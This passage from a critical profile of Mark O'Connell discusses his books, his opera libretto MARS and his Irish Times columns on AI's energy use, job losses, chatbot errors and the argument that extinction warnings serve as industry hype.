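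The closest link between the first and third books is the "magical rationalism" that O'Connell had seen in the transhumanists. Macarthur reasoned that he needed money to have leisure, and that to get it he needed a bank to rob, a gun and a car. Two people died for what O'Connell calls "his own free time", whereas the immortalists, who also wanted more time, did not propose to take it from anyone else.

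In all three books, the narrator suspects his own motives. People also tell stories that excuse themselves, most clearly in the later two. Macarthur treats the murders as an aberration in the life of a courteous man, and a billionaire who thinks collapse is inevitable need not feel responsible for preventing it. This pattern fits "To Be a Machine" less well, because most transhumanists had done nothing that needed excusing.

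O'Connell's method worked best on Macarthur because he could check what Macarthur said against a file. He had nothing similar for Soares's prediction about AI or the preppers' prediction about society, so he could describe the people and his reactions to them but could not test their claims.

### Essays, a fellowship and an opera

O'Connell has kept writing for magazines and newspapers between books. In January 2020, The Guardian published his essay about spending 24 hours alone in a forest. That December, he profiled Cartoon Saloon, an animation studio from his home town of Kilkenny, for The New Yorker. He contributes regularly to The New York Review of Books, where in 2025 he reviewed a book by Alexander Karp of the defence software company Palantir. He also writes a weekly column for The Irish Times.

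In 2024 he returned to the Trinity Long Room Hub as Rooney Writer Fellow. According to Trinity College Dublin, the fellowship began in 2021 and brings a creative writer into the Hub's community of researchers. The novelist Paul Murray held it before him.

His first published work outside nonfiction was the libretto for *MARS*, an opera by the Irish composer Jennifer Walshe. The two got to know each other after *To Be a Machine*, and Walshe approached him while he was researching Mars colonisation for his next book. An early concert version, with two singers and some robots, played in Vienna in 2022. Irish National Opera premiered the full work at the Galway International Arts Festival on July 25, 2025, and then sold out three nights at the Abbey Theatre in Dublin.

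Four women astronauts spend nine months flying to Mars to help save humanity, accompanied by an on-board AI called Arabella. One of them has left behind the memory stick with all the great films on it, so they watch *Real Housewives* instead. During the voyage a billionaire, Axel Parchment, buys the colony, announces that everyone there is now free, and promises to eliminate the "inefficiencies of democracy". One astronaut, Sally, learns that she has been reassigned to a birthing colony. After landing, the crew make a discovery about the planet and have to decide whether the colony should survive. O'Connell had the idea of giving Parchment bad electronic dance music, some of which Walshe made with AI.

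The Irish Times' *Mars review* (2025) gave it five stars, though O'Connell is a columnist for the paper. Other critics liked the production more than the words. Quinn (2025), in *Living in a Walshe World*, found the satire of Musk and Thiel undeveloped and the opening heavy with text. Theartsdesk's critic, in *MARS, Irish National Opera review*, thought the libretto mixed cliché and banality with some good jokes. Parchment, like the billionaires in *Notes from an Apocalypse*, is weak because he is there to stand for something. Opéra de Lille will stage the French premiere in January 2027.

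There is no sign yet of a fourth reported book. The Irish Times' *Nonfiction books coming in 2026* (2026) does not include one among its dozens of titles, and O'Connell's website still listed only three in August 2026.

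## What does he say about AI now, and does it hold up?

When *To Be a Machine* came out in February 2017, O'Connell told The Millions that he was "not a prognosticator of the future", but that AI would come and "displace huge numbers of workers" in a change much bigger than the Industrial Revolution. He called this a crisis "inherent in the logic of capitalism", which tends to replace labour with machines, and he saw nobody in politics trying to prevent it. American politicians were promising to bring factory jobs home. O'Connell thought production might return from China eventually, but only once automation made it cheap enough.

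Two years later he was blunter about capitalism. In *Jeanette Winterson and Mark O'Connell on the Future of Humanity*, a 2019 conversation with the novelist, he described transhumanism as "a radical intensification of that capitalist logic" and said capitalism was now "basically opposed to every human good". He pointed out that he was typing this into Google Drive on an iPhone during a Ryanair flight. He also doubted he could resist a pill that made people smarter if everyone else was taking it, and compared this to doping in professional cycling.

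O'Connell now writes about AI mostly in his Irish Times column, where he also covers Gaza, housing and hurling. About ten of the 50 columns the Irish Times lists from October 2024 to October 2025 are on AI.

### Who owns the machines?

His fullest economic argument is *There's nothing magical or airy about artificial intelligence* (January 4, 2025). He admits he has no idea how ChatGPT turns a prompt into an essay, which makes it feel like magic. He then follows the scholar Kate Crawford, whose book *Atlas of AI* argues that the industry's airy language hides how much energy it uses. His best evidence comes from Ireland, where data centres, most of them around Dublin, were consuming 21% of the country's electricity and were on course for a third by 2030, yet only about 16,000 people worked in them. He is less careful when he claims that ChatGPT uses three litres of cooling water for every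 100 words, since he gives no source.

In the same column he writes that AI's benefit to humanity "may turn out to be negligible" and that AI may wipe out entire sectors of employment. Both could happen if the owners keep the savings, as he expects them to. His worry about energy still looks sound. In *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, the essayist Rebecca Solnit (2026) cites a report that Amazon is backing a gas plant in Texas to power an AI campus. The plant has permits for 7.65 gigawatts and could be the largest gas plant ever built in the United States.

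O'Connell is also interested in what the owners believe. In *Elon Musk sees humanity's purpose as a facilitator of superintelligent AI* (April 26, 2025), he retells a story from the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. At a lunch in Palo Alto, some young AI scientists told Lanier that having a "bio baby" was unethical because parents become committed to their child instead of to the AI of the future. O'Connell connects their view with the English philosopher Nick Land, who wrote that nothing human "makes it out of the near future", and with a post in which Musk called humanity "a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence". A bootloader is the small piece of code that starts a computer's operating system.

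O'Connell takes Musk's remark as contempt for human beings. It may be, but Musk had been warning about AI for a decade, so it could equally be a gloomy prediction. O'Connell doubts that Musk has read Land, so the connection he draws between them is a guess about how ideas spread. His argument is stronger when he draws on his own reporting. When he was researching his book in 2014 and 2015, the idea that people should make way for machines was eccentric even in Silicon Valley, whereas Lanier now hears it constantly.

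In *The War App*, published in the New York Review of Books in September 2025, he wrote about the industry's work for governments. The piece reviews *The Technological Republic*, by Alexander Karp and Nicholas Zamiska. Karp runs Palantir, which Peter Thiel co-founded. O'Connell argues that Karp's pose as an unconventional thinker serves "a consolidation of state power and business interests", usually called the military-industrial complex. There is reason to worry about Palantir's product, whatever Karp's motives. Solnit quotes a 2026 Bloomberg report in which officials said that some personnel at US Central Command had relied too much on the AI in Maven, a Palantir system.

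### Friends, music and essays

Other columns are about what people think chatbots give them. In *AI is already a focus of endless delusion* (March 15, 2025), O'Connell borrows an idea from the philosophers Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer, who argued in 1944 that reason can become a new mythology. He thinks something similar is happening with AI, and that people will respond more irrationally as it becomes more sophisticated. He was struck that people took it seriously when Grok, Musk's chatbot, calculated how likely Trump was to be a Russian asset. He thought Grok was "a kind of luxury search engine with a tendency to make things up" and wasn't thinking at all.

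He also made fun of a post that called a piece of AI classical music "absolutely insanely good". To him it sounded like the work of someone who had half-listened to Bach many years ago. The post was an easy target, and he had been more open-minded in 2017, when his answer to whether a machine could ever make art was "Who knows?" His mockery also fits poorly with his January column on bland music at Spotify, which is summarized with the question of whether listeners will even notice when AI takes over. If they won't, the music's poor quality won't protect musicians.

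In The Irish Times on May 10, 2025, he wrote about Mark Zuckerberg, who had said on a podcast that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants about 15. Zuckerberg suggested that personalised AI could help. O'Connell compared this to a tobacco company treating smoking-related illness by telling people to smoke more. He quoted the novelist David Foster Wallace, who warned in 1996 that it would become ever more pleasant to be alone with images from people "who do not love us but want our money".

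The comparison is fair to Meta, since O'Connell's complaint is that Instagram has already replaced friends' photographs with advertising and influencers. It is less fair to chatbots in general. He calls it "inarguably true" that the internet has made people lonelier but cites no research, and he doesn't distinguish between a chatbot that replaces a friend and one that talks to somebody who has none.

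His argument about writing is more durable. In *Using ChatGPT to write an essay* (July 6, 2025), he compares the practice to lifting weights with a forklift, because nothing can think for you, just as nobody can exercise for you. After he wrote an essay on *Ulysses*, the book "stayed more or less read", and O'Connell says he finds out what he thinks by writing. Progress in AI doesn't weaken this argument, which would hold even if ChatGPT wrote better essays than he does. But for a lot of writing at work, people only need the finished text, and ChatGPT is the right tool for that.

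### Is ChatGPT "worse than useless"?

A week before the forklift column, O'Connell published *I love Wikipedia so much* (2025). According to its summary, ChatGPT "is so unreliable as to be effectively worse than useless". There was evidence for the complaint. Two days later, his fellow columnist Fintan O'Toole wrote in The Irish Times (2025) that AI systems had invented several marriages for him, including one to the late travel writer Dervla Murphy. But "worse than useless" was an exaggeration even then. In January, O'Connell himself had said that ChatGPT could produce "more-or-less serviceable text".

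As a description of what AI can do, "luxury search engine" was wrong within weeks. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, enough for a gold medal. Neither model was the public version of ChatGPT, but the result still counts against the description, because the organisers set new problems every year and there were no answers to look up.

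O'Connell was right that the systems make things up, though, and they were still doing it in 2026. The technology can be very useful to a mathematician, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line. No similar check exists for a lawyer's brief or an intelligence report, so someone in a hurry can miss serious errors. Solnit describes a New Mexico lawyer who filed a brief with fictional witnesses, and a US military report, prepared with AI, that falsely placed nuclear components on a Chinese ship. A source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". O'Connell's warning still applies to people who use AI without checking its output.

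### Have the jobs gone?

His 2017 forecast about workers is harder to judge because he gave no date or number. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 paper by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, reports a 13% relative decline in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI. Employment of more experienced workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. On that evidence, the forecast looks partly right about young people in some jobs and premature about everyone else.

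AI could be worse than useless and still take people's jobs, because an employer might well replace good workers with a bad machine if the machine is cheap. O'Connell's account of capitalism would lead him to expect this. The mistake can be expensive, though. Solnit links to a story about Ford, which rehired 350 veteran engineers after AI failed to match them at quality control.

### Do warnings of extinction sell AI?

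In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the first main stage in building a language model. In a statement that Solnit quotes, he wrote that people in the industry sincerely think AI may kill everyone this decade, and he denied that his warning was "a marketing stunt". He said that executives try to sound sensible in the press but express the same fear in private.

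*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023. Coxon reached far more people than they did. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, backed him up and put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

O'Connell's column *For 10 years, I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (2026) appeared the following week, on September 19. According to the summary published with it, such predictions keep a "viciously recursive" cycle of hype going and help to satisfy the industry's "abysmal hunger" for investors' money. This is the hype argument, the claim that warnings of catastrophe help AI companies by making their products seem powerful and worth investing in. "Recursive" may be a dig at the industry's term "recursive self-improvement", which means an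 AI building better versions of itself. In the hype cycle, the warnings attract money, which pays for more powerful models, which prompt new warnings.

O'Connell had made a related argument in March 2025 about the promise of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can match people at almost any mental task. He wrote that the more hype there was about AGI, the more valuable the companies would become. He added that it was "pretty clear" to him that their leaders believed in it, so his argument does not require anyone to be lying.

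The industry does need the money. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that the growth in demand for computing would require $500 billion of new data centres a year. Companies would need $2 trillion in annual revenue to pay for them, and Bain expected an $800 billion shortfall. To cover that gap, investors have to believe in something much bigger than today's sales, and many do. Anthropic has since raised $107 billion in a record stock market listing, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland's AI power list*. Its warnings evidently did not put investors off, though this doesn't show that the warnings attracted them.

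Other writers take a similar position to O'Connell's. Three days before his column, Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), called the warnings "criti-hype", a term that Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, but argues that the industry treats the danger as a reason to build AI, because responsible people must build it before irresponsible people do. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* points out that the people who warn most loudly, such as Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI, are building what they warn against.

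Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further and calls extinction a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". This is historically wrong, as O'Connell's first book shows. The Wiener passage that Stuart Russell had O'Connell read dates from 1960, when there was no AI industry, and Nate Soares's institute has no AI model to sell. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) notes that more than 30,000 people signed an open letter demanding a pause in AI development, which would hinder companies that want to build faster.

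The companies have not behaved as if fear were good for business, either. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had both walked back their statements about AI wiping out jobs as their companies prepared to go public. If frightening people raised money, they would have had reason to keep making those statements. The retreat is only partial evidence, because the statements were about job losses rather than extinction, and a company might want to calm voters while exciting investors. Lobbying is better evidence. *Going to hell in a handcart pushed by sentient AI* (The Irish Times, 2025) reports that when Soares took his warning to Congress in 2025, Silicon Valley had more than $200 million ready to spend on unseating politicians who resisted the push for smarter AI. Soares said that sympathetic politicians kept quiet for fear of sounding "too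 doom-ery".

Coxon's denial is weak evidence on its own, since anyone running a marketing stunt would deny it too. The fact that he resigned and accused both of his employers of acting irresponsibly is stronger evidence. But even if he had been paid to give the warning, the danger could be real, so the warning would still be worth checking.

The AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) does examine the claims themselves in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He thinks extinction by 2030 is absurd and that some of Coxon's claims are speculative or outside his expertise, but he defends Coxon against personal attacks and treats him as a good witness to what people inside the companies believe. Seymour also addresses the substance, arguing that a language model has no more inner goals than a thermostat. But a thermostat with a faulty sensor can overheat a house, and Russell's cancer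 example requires only a machine that is very good at finding ways to do what it was told, whether or not it wants anything.

The hype argument is most useful as a reason to ask who gains when a company calls its own product dangerous, but it cannot show that the product is safe. Seymour adds that talk of extinction distracts from the damage AI is already doing, which is the damage O'Connell usually writes about, but people can worry about both. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* is as hostile to the companies as O'Connell is, and it treats the risk of catastrophe as one more reason to take the technology away from them.
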